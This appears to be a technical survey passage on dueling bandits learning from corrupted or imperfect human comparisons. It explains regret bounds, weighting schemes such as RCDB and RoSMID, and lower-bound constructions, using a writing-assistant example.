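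He, Zhou, Zhang and Gu used similar weights in 2022 for learners who observe values. Di and colleagues adapted them to answers that pass through a link function. Both h and β contain C, so RCDB needs either C or an upper bound on it to run. If an upper bound is used, it replaces C in the guarantee.

### What happens without the weights

If every duel gets full weight, a reversed answer about an unexplored pair can shift the estimate by a constant amount instead of h. To remain valid, β must then include a term proportional to C, and multiplying that term by √T gives a regret bound of order C√T. Di and colleagues list a guarantee of this kind, dC√T, for an earlier algorithm designed for learners who observe values.

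Shi and colleagues argue that the multiplication by √T can occur when a learner fits all answers with equal weight and sets its confidence radius as if the only noise were random. They state that on some problem this learner's regret is at least of order C√T, or of order T if that is smaller. The learner treats corrupted answers as information about the options, and because its confidence radius is too small to include the truth, it can keep favoring a bad option for many rounds. For T = 1,000,000, C = 100 and ten features, C√T is 100,000, while RCDB's corruption term dC is 1,000, ignoring κ and constants.

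The evidence for this lower bound is less direct than for the one by Di and colleagues. Shi and colleagues show how to turn their problem into one with observed values whose averages an adversary can shift, but they take the step that yields C√T from earlier papers on such problems and do not construct the bad case themselves. Their result also concerns a learner that ignores corruption. For an unweighted learner that widens its radius to allow for C, C√T is an upper bound, so the actual loss could be smaller.

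### One reversed answer in a thousand

Even with the weights, a small share of reversed answers can dominate the regret. The figures below show the two terms in RCDB's guarantee for d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, leaving out constants, logarithms and the common factor 1/κ.

| Reversed answers, C | Share of all answers | Learning term, d√T | Corruption term, dC | Sum per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.011 |
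| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.110 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.010 |

The two terms are equal when C = √T, regardless of d and κ, because both terms contain them. With a million rounds, that is 1,000 reversed answers, or 0.1%. This share falls as the run gets longer, from 1% for 10,000 rounds to 0.01% for 100 million. In the last row, the bound is no longer informative because it allows a loss of about one unit in every round.

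If an adversary reverses a fixed share of the answers, C grows in proportion to T, and so does the regret. At 1%, the average loss per round stays near 0.1/κ in this calculation, however long the assistant runs. Since the lower bound has the same form, no algorithm could remove this loss in the worst case. The worst case assumes an adversary who chooses when to reverse answers. If a faulty button instead reversed 1% of the answers at random, the assistant would need only about 4% more comparisons.

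### When the link function is nearly flat

The factor 1/κ can matter more than anything else in the bound. The slope of the logistic link at a utility difference x is

1/(2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ).

If feature vectors have length at most 1 and θ has length at most B, utilities lie between −B and B, and their differences can reach 2B. The smallest slope is then κ = 1/(2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)), so 1/κ grows roughly like e^(2B), or by a factor of about 7.4 for each additional unit of B once B is large.

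| B | Largest utility difference | Better option's chance of winning at that difference | 1/κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88.1% | 9.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 98.2% | 56.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 99.75% | 405 |
| 5 | 10 | 99.995% | 22,028 |

RCDB builds its matrix V as if every duel were as lopsided, and therefore as uninformative, as the worst case allows. With B = 5, d = 10, a million rounds and no corruption, its regret bound is about 220 million. The bound is vacuous in this case because regret can't exceed 20 per round, or 20 million in total.

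Most duels aren't that lopsided once the learner has found good options. When two drafts are nearly equal in utility, the logistic slope is close to ¼. Di and colleagues use this in a second algorithm, RCDB-S (the S is for sigmoid, another name for the logistic function). After choosing a pair, RCDB-S calculates the largest utility difference its data still allow between the two options, and then the slope of the link at that difference. The true slope can't be lower, because the logistic link gets flatter as the difference grows. RCDB-S replaces κ with this slope in a second matrix, unless κ is larger, and uses that matrix to choose later pairs. With B = 5, a duel whose utility difference is certain to be at most 1 has a slope of at least 0.197, so it counts over 4,000 times as much as it would with κ.

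The regret of RCDB-S under the logistic link is at most of order

dB^1.5·√T + dBC/κ + d²B²(1/κ² + B/κ),

up to logarithms. The term that grows with √T no longer contains κ, so its dependence on the utility range is polynomial instead of exponential. The last term covers a warm-up period in which the learner still shows options that are far apart. It doesn't grow with T, but it can be huge. With d = 10 and B = 1, it is about 10,000, the same as the √T term after a million rounds. With B = 5 it is more than 10¹², and the √T term would take about 10²⁰ rounds to catch up. For wide utility ranges, then, the improvement is a statement about the limit of very long runs.

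RCDB-S also leaves 1/κ in the corruption term. Di and colleagues explain that a strong adversary can wait for duels in which the link function is nearly flat and flip those answers. Since RCDB-S improves only the √T learning term, the corruption term exceeds it at a lower level of corruption than under RCDB. For d = 10, B = 1 and a million rounds, this happens at about 105 reversed answers instead of 1,000.

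It is not known whether a loss of this size is unavoidable under the logistic link. The lower bound of order dC/κ uses a link function with slope κ everywhere, including at zero, where the logistic slope is ¼. The two-draft argument gives a much smaller lower bound for the logistic link. Hiding a utility gap of x takes σ(x) − ½ flips per duel, and the learner loses x on average, so the loss per flip is x/(σ(x) − ½). That is 4.3 for a gap of 1 and 20 for a gap of 10. In the guarantee for RCDB-S with B = 5, the corresponding factor B/κ is about 110,000, before multiplying by d.

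### Late answers, several sources and rare bad outcomes

Three papers from 2026 use the same kind of weighting in settings closer to practice. All three algorithms need a figure for the amount of corruption.

Oh studies duels in which answers arrive late and the learner sees some features only after it has shown the options. A missing answer can distort the estimate about as much as a reversed one, so Oh's algorithm, RCDP-UCB, treats the two alike. It sets the threshold to √d/(C + D), where D bounds, up to constants and logarithms, the number of answers outstanding at any one time. D is the average delay if delays are random, and √Λ if an adversary chooses delays that total Λ rounds. The square root arises because each outstanding answer has been delayed at least since its duel, so keeping n answers outstanding at once takes at least 1 + 2 + … + n rounds of delay, or roughly n²/2. For example,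 a total delay of 10,000 rounds can hold back at most about 141 answers at a time.

The weights in RCDP-UCB depend on all the pairs shown so far, including those whose answers are still missing. An adversary therefore can't change a weight by delaying an answer, and the effects of delay and corruption add instead of multiplying. The resulting regret is of order d(√T + C + D), plus a term for learning to predict the late features from the early ones. This term is of order √T, with factors for the number of features, if the relationship is linear, and it grows faster with T if the relationship is harder to learn. Setting the algorithm's threshold requires knowing both C and D, but not whether the delays are random or chosen by an adversary.

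For the case without late features, Oh also proves a lower bound, which contains a delay term of order d times the average delay when delays are random. The example behind it uses options with utilities as high as d/4, so a learner without any answers loses an amount proportional to d in every round simply because the utilities are so large. The bound is therefore weaker evidence of a close match with the upper bound than it seems. In the example by Di and colleagues, no utility exceeds ¼, and the factor d instead reflects the difficulty of the search.

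Shi and colleagues study learners who receive answers from several sources, such as different annotators or automated judges. The learner carries out a multi-step task, and each of M sources compares the result with that of a reference policy, a fixed rule for choosing actions. The corruption budget ω limits the total amount by which each source's winning probabilities may depart from the true ones over T rounds. They prove an upper bound on regret of order √(T/M) + ω, leaving out factors for the complexity of the problem, and a lower bound of order max(√(T/M), ω).

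Averaging M answers reduces random noise by a factor of √M but does not reduce errors the sources share, and the lower bound uses sources that all hide the same option. Corruption therefore begins to dominate at a lower level when there are more sources. Over a million rounds, this happens at ω = 1,000 with one source and at ω = 100 with a hundred. If the learner must also learn how its actions affect the task, regret has another term of order √T, which more sources cannot reduce because they all judge the same attempt.

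The paper's introduction describes systematic and persistent errors in feedback, which are the hardest case for this kind of guarantee. If an annotator always overrates long letters by the same amount, the total error grows in proportion to T, and so does the regret bound. The guarantee is useful when the average error goes to zero. The algorithm needs an upper bound on ω, and if the true value is higher, the only remaining guarantee is the trivial one that regret can't exceed T.

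Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, consider a learner that cares about rare bad outcomes. Its goal is to maximize the average result over the worst fraction r of outcomes, a measure known as conditional value at risk. With r = 0.2, for example, only the worst fifth counts. In each round the learner carries out a task with several steps, a person compares the outcome with a fixed reference, and a strong adversary may reverse the answer, up to C times in all. When the learner knows how its actions affect the task, its regret is at most of order

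(d/κ)·√(T/r) + dC/(κr),

up to logarithms and smaller terms. At r = 1 the goal is the ordinary average, and the rate is the same as for RCDB. At r = 0.2, the learning term is about 2.2 times as large and the corruption term is five times as large. Corruption then dominates after about 450 reversed answers in a million rounds, instead of 1,000.

The two terms grow at different rates because of how the measure weights outcomes. An outcome in the worst fifth counts five times as much as it would in an ordinary average, so an error that affects only those outcomes can have five times the effect. But the weights still average to one across all outcomes, which limits the learning term to square-root growth. Ni and Lai give no matching lower bound, so the dependence on r may not be the best possible. Their algorithm takes an upper bound on C as an input.

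They also test the effect of the weights in a small simulated task with nine possible choices and r = 0.2. They compare the weighted algorithm with a version that gives every answer full weight and widens its confidence radius to allow for C. After 6,000 rounds with 20 reversed answers, the average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700 with the weights and between 5,367 and 5,505 without them, depending on which of four attacks the adversary used. The weighted version did better in all ten trials under every attack.

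A third version ignored corruption, and Ni and Lai report that it sometimes had lower regret than the versions that allow for it. Its confidence radius was smaller, so it explored less. With 80 reversed answers, however, the true parameters fell outside that radius at some point in every trial, so the theory no longer bounds its regret.

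## Human errors that shrink with experience

The adversaries in the previous section can spend their whole corruption budget on the duels where it does the most damage. Ordinary users don't target their errors this way. Someone who has never needed a formal letter may badly misjudge the first few formal drafts but hardly misjudge the hundredth. Cheng and colleagues (ICLR 2025) ask whether it is easier to learn from feedback whose errors fade like this than from arbitrarily corrupted feedback.

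They conclude that learning is no easier when errors fade. Their argument supports this for how regret grows with the number of rounds T, but the published proof does not support their claim that the lower bound also grows in proportion to the number of features d. Results for a closely related problem suggest that fading errors do make learning easier when there are many features.

### How fast the errors fade

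Feedback is ρ-imperfect, for some ρ between 0 and 1, if the utility shift in every round t satisfies

|c_t| ≤ s·t^(ρ−1),

where s is a constant. A small ρ means that errors fade quickly. At ρ = 1 they need not fade at all. The definition limits only the size of the errors. A shift may favor either option, and it may depend on the pair, the true utilities and everything that happened before. The user is therefore still a strong adversary, but one with a cap on each round.

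The idea comes from earlier models of recommender systems, in which users don't know how much they will like each item and act on estimates that improve with use. Suppose a user judges formal letters by averaging n independent experiences with them. The error of that average shrinks like 1/√n, so if every round adds one experience, ρ is 0.5. If experiences become rarer, with only about √t in the first t rounds, the error shrinks like t^(−1/4) and ρ is 0.75. Cheng and colleagues cite behavioral studies to support the premise that people's errors decrease as they interact with a system.

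The table shows the caps for s = 1 over a million rounds.

| Round | Largest shift, ρ = 0.5 | Largest shift, ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.316 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Total over all rounds | 2,000 | 42,200 |

The caps add up to about s·T^ρ/ρ. The paper gives the total as at most s·T^ρ, leaving out the factor 1/ρ, which is at most 2 when ρ is at least 0.5 and doesn't affect any rate. By the end of the run the errors are tiny. Under the logistic link, a shift of 0.032 changes a winning probability by less than one percentage point.

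### Why tiny errors are enough

Cheng and colleagues state that for every learner there is a strongly concave utility function and a ρ-imperfect user for which the dueling regret is at least of order

d·max(√T, T^ρ),

even if the learner knows ρ. The √T part doesn't involve corruption. It comes from a bound that Ohad Shamir proved in 2013 for learners who observe noisy values.

An example with two drafts shows where T^ρ comes from. The cap falls from round to round and reaches its lowest value, s·T^(ρ−1), in the last round. A user whose errors never exceed that value therefore satisfies the definition in every round. If the utilities of the two drafts differ by exactly s·T^(ρ−1), this user's errors can hide the difference throughout the run. By the two-world argument of the previous section, the learner's average loss is then s·T^(ρ−1) in utility per round, or s·T^ρ in total.

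With ρ = 0.75, s = 1 and a million rounds, the hidden difference is 0.032. Under the logistic link, about 36,000 uncorrupted comparisons would be enough to detect it at three standard errors. With these human errors, a million comparisons provide no information about it, and the average utility regret is about 31,600.

Shrinking errors don't help the learner, because the adversary doesn't need large errors early on. It uses the same small error in every round, which takes up a fraction ρ of the permitted total, here 31,600 out of 42,200. Waiting for the user to gain experience doesn't help either, because the errors in the last rounds are still as large as the difference they hide. If ρ is below 0.5, the errors can only hide a difference smaller than 1/√T, which the learner could not have detected even from honest answers. The bound therefore depends on the larger of √T and T^ρ.

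### The proof for curved utility

The paper's case is harder for the adversary because the learner can choose a compromise from a continuous range of options. The proof starts with learners who observe noisy values and then moves to comparisons.

Suppose the writing assistant has a single dial a for formality, and the utility of a setting is

u(a) = θa − ½a².

Here θ is either +β or −β, and the learner doesn't know which. (This β is unrelated to RCDB's confidence radius.) As before, the setting a falls short of the best one by ½(a − θ)².

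The adversary adds the shift −θa to the value of each setting the learner tries. The learner then sees −½a² plus noise, which is the same for both signs, so its choices can't depend on θ. Averaged over the two signs, the shortfall at setting a is

½ × [½(a − β)² + ½(a + β)²] = ½(a² + β²).

The learner does best by leaving the dial at zero, and even then it loses ½β² per round.

The cap on the adversary limits how large β can be. The shift has size β|a|, which is at most β² if the dial runs from −β to β. The adversary therefore stays within the cap in every round if β² = s·T^(ρ−1), and the regret over T rounds is then at least ½s·T^ρ. For ρ = 0.75, s = 1 and a million rounds, β is about 0.18 and the regret is at least 15,800.

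Cheng and colleagues extend the lower bound from observed values to comparisons by splitting a dueling learner's choices into two streams, one with the first option of every pair and one with the second. If the learner's utility regret were less than twice the bound, at least one stream would have regret below the bound, which they rule out. Under the linear link, dueling regret is half of utility regret, so the same rate applies to dueling regret.

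This step has a gap because each stream depends on answers about both options, whereas the lower bound covers learners who see only the value of the option they try. Kumagai's argument avoids this gap by replacing each comparison with two observed values, but it needs a link function that matches the noise.

Fortunately, the adversary can hide the sign in a duel directly. If the learner shows a and b, the shift −θ(a − b) leaves a winning probability of

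σ(½b² − ½a²),

which doesn't contain θ, whatever the link function. This shift can be as large as 2β², so β² has to be half as large as before. But the learner now shows two options per round and loses at least ½β² on each, so the utility regret is again at least ½s·T^ρ.

The dial in this example is very narrow, and it gets narrower as T grows. On a wider dial, a learner that knew the formula for u could try extreme settings, where the effect of the sign is larger than the cap can hide. A small change to the utility function closes this loophole:

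u(a) = −½a² ± β²·tanh(a/β),

where tanh is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. The part that depends on the sign never exceeds β², however far the learner turns the dial. Both versions are strongly concave, with second derivatives between −1.77 and −0.23, and the average shortfall at any setting is at least 0.36β². The constant in the lower bound is smaller than before, but T^ρ remains.

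Linear utility doesn't need this fix. If u(a) = θa for a between −1 and 1, the shift −θa has magnitude at most β, so the adversary can set β = s·T^(ρ−1). The average shortfall is β per round, which again gives s·T^ρ. This version resolves a question that Fan Yao and colleagues left open in 2022. They had designed an algorithm for recommending items to users who are still learning their own tastes, but had no lower bound to compare it with. According to Cheng and colleagues, the new bound implies that no algorithm can improve on that algorithm's dependence on T.

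### Does the loss grow with the number of features?

When the action a has d coordinates, the utility is θ·a − ½‖a‖², and each of the d entries of θ is +β or −β. For observed values, Cheng and colleagues state a lower bound of ¼d·s·T^ρ if d is at most T^(1−ρ)/s. The factor d would follow if all d signs stayed hidden, since the learner would then lose ½β² per round on every coordinate. However, the adversary may not be able to hide them all without exceeding the cap.

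The published proof treats each coordinate separately. For coordinate i, it uses the shift −θ_i·a_i, which is at most β² in size and hides the sign of θ_i. It then adds up the losses from all d signs. But these losses come from a different shift for each i, and in any one run the user's errors follow a single rule.

The problem already appears with two dials. If both signs are positive and the learner sets both dials to β, the signs together add 2β² to the value. A shift of −β² hides the first dial's contribution but not the second's, so the learner can find out the second sign and lose nothing on that dial. Hiding both contributions takes a shift of −2β².

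In general, a rule that always hides all d signs has to remove the whole of θ·a. It may also add a term that doesn't depend on θ, but such a term can't lower the largest shift needed over all choices of signs. That shift is dβ² when every dial is at β or −β. To respect the cap, the adversary has to set β² = s·T^(ρ−1)/d. The learner's loss over T rounds is then

½dβ² × T = ½s·T^ρ,

and d has canceled out. Repaired in this way, the argument supports T^ρ but not d·T^ρ.

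The adversary can do somewhat better by hiding the signs almost always instead of always. As long as the learner knows nothing about the signs, the d terms θ_i·a_i behave like independent coin flips of size at most β². Most of them cancel, so their sum is typically about √d·β² in size. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such sums, the sum stays below √d·β²·√(2·log(2T²)) in all T rounds with probability at least 1 − 1/T. The last factor is about 7.5 for a million rounds. The adversary can therefore set β² = s·T^(ρ−1)/(7.5√d), and the regret is at least of order √d·T^ρ, up to the logarithmic factor. In this example, the bound improves on T^ρ starting at about 57 dials.

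The same √d appears in what is known about linear utility with observed values. Liu and colleagues write C∞ for the sum of each round's largest corruption over all options, and give an algorithm with regret of order

d√T + √d·C∞,

up to logarithms. A lower bound by Tor Lattimore and colleagues has the same form. Under ρ-imperfect feedback the cap for each round applies to every option and doesn't depend on what the learner does, so C∞ is at most about s·T^ρ/ρ. A learner who knows ρ can therefore achieve d√T + √d·T^ρ.

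That conflicts with the linear version of the claim by Cheng and colleagues, in which the regret for observed values is at least ⅛d·s·T^ρ. The two statements can't both be true when ρ is above 0.5, the run is long, and d is large compared with the logarithmic factors. The proof of the linear version has the same flaw, because it also hides one coordinate at a time.

Another bound in the same paper by Liu and colleagues also has a factor of √d in its corruption term. They show that an earlier, deterministic algorithm has regret of order d√T + √d·√(T × Σc_t²), up to logarithmic factors, where Σc_t² is the sum of the squared corruption on the options the learner chose. With ρ = 0.75 and s = 1, √(T × Σc_t²) is at most about 1.4·T^0.75.

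Arbitrary corruption is worse than fading errors because a strong adversary can save its budget for the option it wants to hide. For linear utility with observed values, Di and Gu list matching upper and lower bounds in which the corruption term is √d·C∞ if corruption is measured by its maximum over options, and d·C if only the corruption on the chosen option counts. The adversary achieves the larger loss by saving its budget, which fading errors don't permit for long. In Di and colleagues' lower bound for duels, the adversary has to hide a utility difference of ¼ whenever the good option appears. With s = 1, a shift of ¼ is within the cap on fading errors only in the first 16 rounds if ρ = 0.5, and in the first 256 rounds if ρ = 0.75.

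For linear utility with observed values, the corruption term is smaller by a factor of about √d for fading errors than for arbitrary ones, although the rate in T is the same. This doesn't disprove the bound d·T^ρ for comparisons, since the algorithm of Liu and colleagues needs observed values, but it removes the support for the bound, which rests on a claim about observed values. The 2024 version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues concluded that learning from fading errors is as hard as learning from arbitrary corruption. The ICLR version says only that the lower bound "hints" at this, because the lower bounds for arbitrary corruption concern other kinds of options and utility.

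### An algorithm that knows how fast the errors fade

When ρ is known, algorithms can match the rate in T. For linear utility, RCDB does so because it withstands any corruption within its budget. For strongly concave utility, Cheng and colleagues give an algorithm called RoSMID (robustified stochastic mirror descent for imperfect dueling), whose regret is at most of order d·max(√T, T^ρ), up to logarithmic factors. RoSMID is Kumagai's gradient method with a learning rate that depends on ρ.

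With a single dial, a round works roughly as follows. The assistant shows its current setting a and a nearby setting a + r or a − r, each with probability ½. If the current setting wins, the assistant records 1/r when it tried a + r and −1/r when it tried a − r. If the current setting loses, it records zero. The average of this record is

[P(a beats a + r) − P(a beats a − r)] / (2r).

A positive average means the drafts get worse to the right, so the assistant moves the dial to the left. A negative average means the opposite. The learning rate η determines how far it moves. With d dials, the assistant tries a random direction and multiplies the record by d, because one answer contains information about only one of d directions. The full algorithm also adjusts r and the size of the move near the edge of the range to keep every setting inside it.

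The distance r shrinks roughly like 1/√(ηt) as the run goes on. Once the assistant is close to the best setting, comparing nearby settings adds little regret. But the algorithm divides each answer by r, so errors affect the record more as r shrinks.

The learning rate is

η = √(log T) / (d·T^max(½, ρ)).

For ρ up to 0.5, this has the same dependence on T as without corruption. For ρ = 0.75 and a million rounds, it is about 32 times smaller. The assistant moves more cautiously and, late in the run, compares settings up to 5.6 times as far apart. A given misperception then matters less because the true difference between the two settings is larger.

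### How the analysis works

A shift c changes the winning probability by at most |c| times L, the steepest slope of σ, so it biases the estimated gradient by at most dL|c|/r. Since r shrinks like 1/√(ηt), the bias is of order

d·|c|·√(ηt).

An error of 0.01 biases the gradient up to ten times as much in round 1,000,000 as in round 10,000. When ρ is above 0.5, the errors shrink more slowly than r, so the bias can grow over time.

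Cheng and colleagues then split the regret into two parts. One is the regret of decision, which the algorithm would suffer even with an unbiased gradient. Leaving out constants, it is at most

(log T)/η + d²ηT.

The term with 1/η bounds the regret from comparing settings at distance r and from moving slowly, and the term with η bounds the regret from random noise in the gradient. With ρ = 0.75 and the learning rate above, the first term is of order d·T^0.75 and the second is of order d·T^0.25, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm therefore incurs more regret from slow learning in exchange for protection against errors.

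The other part is the feedback error, which is the harm from the bias. In each round it is at most twice the bias times the distance between the current setting and the best one. Strong concavity limits that distance to √(2 × shortfall/m), where the shortfall is u* − u(a) and m measures the curvature. Near the best setting, a push in the wrong direction does little harm. Apart from terms of order d·T^ρ or smaller, the feedback error is therefore at most of order

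d·√η × Σ √t·|c_t|·√(shortfall in round t).

This bound is circular because it depends on the shortfalls, which themselves make up the regret. Cheng and colleagues therefore start with a crude bound and improve it repeatedly. At first they assume only that the distance to the best setting never exceeds the width of the range. This gives a regret bound of order T^((1+ρ)/2), or T^0.875 for ρ = 0.75. If the total regret is no larger than that, most shortfalls must be small, so the feedback error must also be smaller than the crude bound allows.

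To see how much each repetition gains, suppose the regret is at most of order T^x. Under ρ-imperfect feedback, √t·|c_t| is at most s·t^(ρ−½), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ t^(ρ−½)·√(shortfall) ≤ √(Σ t^(2ρ−1)) × √(total shortfall),

which is of order T^ρ × T^(x/2). (The corresponding lemma in the paper leaves out a factor of √T, but the calculation that uses it has the right exponent.) Multiplying by √η, which is of order T^(−ρ/2), gives a new bound with exponent (x + ρ)/2, halfway between the old exponent and ρ. For ρ = 0.75 the exponents run 0.875, 0.8125, 0.781, 0.766 and so on toward 0.75. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the corresponding bounds are about 178,000, 75,000, 49,000 and 39,000, and they approach 31,600.

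Repeating the argument without end would be useless if the constant grew each time, and the paper spends some effort on finding one that stays the same. There is a shorter way. The bounds above say that the regret R satisfies R ≤ A + B√R, where A and B² are both of order d·T^ρ, up to logarithms. Since B√R is at most ½R + ½B², it follows that

R ≤ 2A + B²,

which is the final bound in a single step.

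The upper bound is tighter in its dependence on T than on s or d. RoSMID's learning rate contains ρ but not s, so B² grows with the square of s. Doubling all the errors can therefore quadruple this part of the upper bound, while the lower bound only doubles. Dividing the learning rate by s would remove the mismatch for s above 1, but s, like ρ, would then have to be known in advance. The constant in A also depends on the shape of the option set and can grow with d, as in Kumagai's original bound. For strongly concave utility, the lower bound that remains after the check on d is of order √d·T^ρ, up to logarithms, so the best dependence on d is still unknown.

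### Where the fading matters

The bias estimate, the split into two parts and the bound on the feedback error hold for any utility shifts with the same total. Only the step that replaces √t·|c_t| with s·t^(ρ−½) uses the assumption that errors fade over time. This assumption rules out large errors late in the run.

Suppose a user judges drafts perfectly for 999,000 rounds and then misjudges every pair by a full unit in the last 1,000. The total corruption is 1,000, half of what ρ = 0.5 with s = 1 allows over a million rounds. But after the Cauchy–Schwarz step, the feedback error depends on the sum of t·c_t². Fading errors with ρ = 0.5 keep this sum at or below one million, while the late errors bring it to about a billion, which makes B about 32 times as large. By then the assistant is comparing settings that are very close together, so an error of one unit is much larger than the difference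 between them.

If the errors do not fade, the repeated improvement fails and this analysis gives only the crude exponent (1 + ρ)/2, which for ρ = 0.5 means T^0.75 instead of √T. The lower bound does not indicate that the extra loss is unavoidable. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether some algorithm can achieve d√T + d·T^ρ for strongly concave utility when the errors may come at any time.

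## Unknown corruption by an adversary who sees each choice

RCDB takes the corruption budget C as an input, and RoSMID takes the rate ρ at which errors fade. Someone who runs a writing assistant is unlikely to know either number. An agnostic algorithm works without them, but a strong adversary, who sees each choice before acting, can exploit any such algorithm that does well on honest answers. With a fairly small amount of corruption, the adversary can make it lose a constant amount in nearly every round.

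*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves this for linear utility and learners who observe values. Suppose an agnostic algorithm's expected clean regret is at most R on every problem in the class, where R is well below T. Then there is a problem on which corruption of order R/d raises its expected regret to order T. The smallest possible R is of order d√T, so corruption of order √T is enough to raise the expected regret of any agnostic algorithm with the best clean regret to order T.

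Bogunovic and colleagues had already proved this for two options and two features. If clean regret stays below R with high probability, and R is at most T/16, corruption of 2R leads to regret of order T. They say the proof can be adapted to more general cases but don't do this. The version by He and colleagues covers any number of features and shows that the adversary needs less corruption when there are more features.

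### How to hide the best option cheaply

In this example, d = 10, T = 1,000,000 and R = d√T = 10,000, ignoring constants. There are ten options, each with its own feature. In the first of two worlds, nothing is corrupted, one option has value ¼, and the other nine have value ⅛.

A learner with low clean regret rarely tries options that look bad. Each try of one of the nine lesser options adds ⅛ to the regret, so a learner whose regret is at most 10,000 makes at most 80,000 such tries on average. It therefore tries at least one of the nine no more than 80,000/9, or about 8,900, times on average. By Markov's inequality, it tries that option at most twice that many times, or about 17,800, in at least half of all runs.

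In the second world, this neglected option has value ⅜ and is the best of the ten. Whenever the learner tries it, the adversary lowers the observed value to ⅛, which uses ¼ unit of corruption. A strong adversary needs to corrupt only the rounds in which the learner tries the option, so 17,800 tries use about 4,440 units. Until the budget runs out, the learner sees exactly what it would see in the first world and makes the same choices. In at least half of all runs, it therefore almost never tries the best option and loses at least ⅛ in each of the other 982,000 rounds, or about 123,000 in total.

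The scale R/d is 1,000 here, and the constants in the proof raise it to 4,440. The gap of ⅛ does not affect this figure, because halving the gap would allow twice as many tries of the neglected option under the same regret limit but would also halve the corruption needed to hide each one.

Longer runs make the damage larger relative to the corruption. Over 100 million rounds, d√T is 100,000, and about 44,400 units of corruption (0.04% of the number of rounds) cause a loss of about 12.5 million. An algorithm given C has a guarantee of order d√T + dC, or about 544,000 ignoring constants and logarithms.

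Knowing C helps because the learner can keep testing the options until the adversary must have run out of budget. If it knew that C was 4,440, it could try each of the nine options 17,800 times. In the clean world, these tests would cause a regret of about 20,000, twice the limit R. The theorem doesn't apply to this learner because it accepts more clean regret in return for protection against corruption.

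Not knowing the corruption level C matters as much as the adversary's strength. When C is known, Di and Gu achieve regret of order √(dT log K) + dC for K options, up to logarithmic factors, even if the true values change from round to round.

Choosing at random doesn't help an agnostic learner, because the proof uses only the average number of tries. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that a weak adversary would have to corrupt the hidden option in all T rounds. In the example, that would take 250,000 units instead of 4,440. The methods in the next section, which adapt to unknown corruption by a weak adversary, depend on this difference.

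### Noise and comparisons

The hard example used by He and colleagues has no noise. Their theorem covers it because they require the algorithm to work at every noise level from zero up to some limit. But the proof doesn't show whether an algorithm designed only for noisy feedback could do better.

*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun, 2026) closes this gap for Gaussian noise in a footnote. The proof uses the same random noise and the same random choices by the learner in both worlds. The adversary subtracts the hidden option's extra value and leaves the noise in place, so the two records are identical until the learner has tried the option more often than the budget allows. The learner tries it that often in at most half of all runs, and in the others it loses a constant amount in almost every round. The corruption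 is still of order R/d.

For comparisons, Di and colleagues cite the theorem by He and colleagues to argue that their own algorithm is optimal for unknown C, but they don't prove a version for duels. The theorem's argument does carry over. Suppose the utilities are the same as before and the link function is σ(x) = ½ + x, as in Di and colleagues' lower bound for known C. The hidden option, worth ⅜, beats the option worth ¼ in 62.5% of duels, and the adversary has to make it appear to win only 37.5%. It beats each of the others in 75% of duels, and the adversary has to make it appear to win half. In both cases the adversary can do this by reversing some of the hidden option's wins, at an average of ¼ of a flip per duel.

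Each duel shows two options, and utility regret counts the shortfall of both. A clean regret of 10,000 therefore again limits the nine lesser options to 80,000 appearances, and in at least half of all runs the neglected one appears in at most 17,800 duels. Hiding it takes about 4,440 flips on average. The number depends on the outcomes of the duels and has a standard deviation of about 60, so a budget of 4,700 is almost always enough. The learner's regret is then nearly 250,000 over a million rounds, twice as much as before, because both of the options it shows are usually inferior.

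The attack needs fewer flips under the logistic link because the link's slope near zero is ¼ instead of 1. Hiding the same utilities takes about 0.062 flips per duel, or roughly 1,100 in total, which is about one answer in 900.

An adversary who shifts utilities can do the same under any link function. The adversary makes the hidden option look worth ⅛ by shifting utility by ¼ against it in each of its duels with another option. These shifts total at most about 4,440 units of utility.

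### When the learner can't neglect an option

The proof relies on an option that the learner can ignore without losing information about the others. Some problems have no such option. For example, the trade-off doesn't apply when utility is strongly concave over a continuous range, because comparisons near the current setting keep showing which way to move.

Bogunovic and colleagues describe another exception, for learners who observe values. In their setting the options on offer change every round, and their features contain enough random variation that even a learner who always picks the apparent best collects information in every direction. This greedy learner doesn't know C and never explores on purpose. Its regret is still at most of order

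(√(dT) + C)/λ₀,

up to logarithms, against a strong adversary. The number λ₀ measures how much the features of the chosen options vary in the direction where they vary least.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, whose hard example offers the same ten options in every round. In that example, a learner with low regret leaves nine features almost untested. When the options vary, a learner with low regret still gets information about every feature, so the adversary can't mislead it about a rarely tested feature with little corruption. The drawback is the factor 1/λ₀, which is at least d if feature vectors have length at most 1 and can be far larger if the options are similar. For a writing assistant, the condition would require drafts that differ from round to round in every feature that matters to the user.

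### A tolerance fixed in advance

When options can be neglected, it is practical to decide beforehand how much corruption to withstand. He et al. proposed this for observed values, and Di et al. apply it to duels by running RCDB with a tolerance threshold C̄ in place of the unknown C.

If C is at most C̄, the regret is with high probability at most of order

(d√T + d·C̄)/κ,

up to logarithms. If C exceeds C̄, the only remaining guarantee is that regret can't grow faster than T.

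The bound depends on C̄ rather than C, so the guarantee does not improve when no answers are corrupted. The table compares two thresholds with an algorithm that knows C, for d = 10 and a million rounds. As before, the figures omit constants, logarithms and the common factor 1/κ.

| Reversed answers, C | Guarantee if C is known | Threshold 1,000 | Threshold 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 110,000 |
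| 500 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 110,000 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 110,000 |
| 5,000 | 60,000 | none | 110,000 |
| 10,000 | 110,000 | none | 110,000 |
| 20,000 | 210,000 | none | none |

The threshold of 1,000 is √T, where the two terms are equal, so the bound is twice what it would be without protection. The factor is two for every T, so the protection doesn't change the rate in T, d and κ. However, it covers only 0.1% of the answers here.

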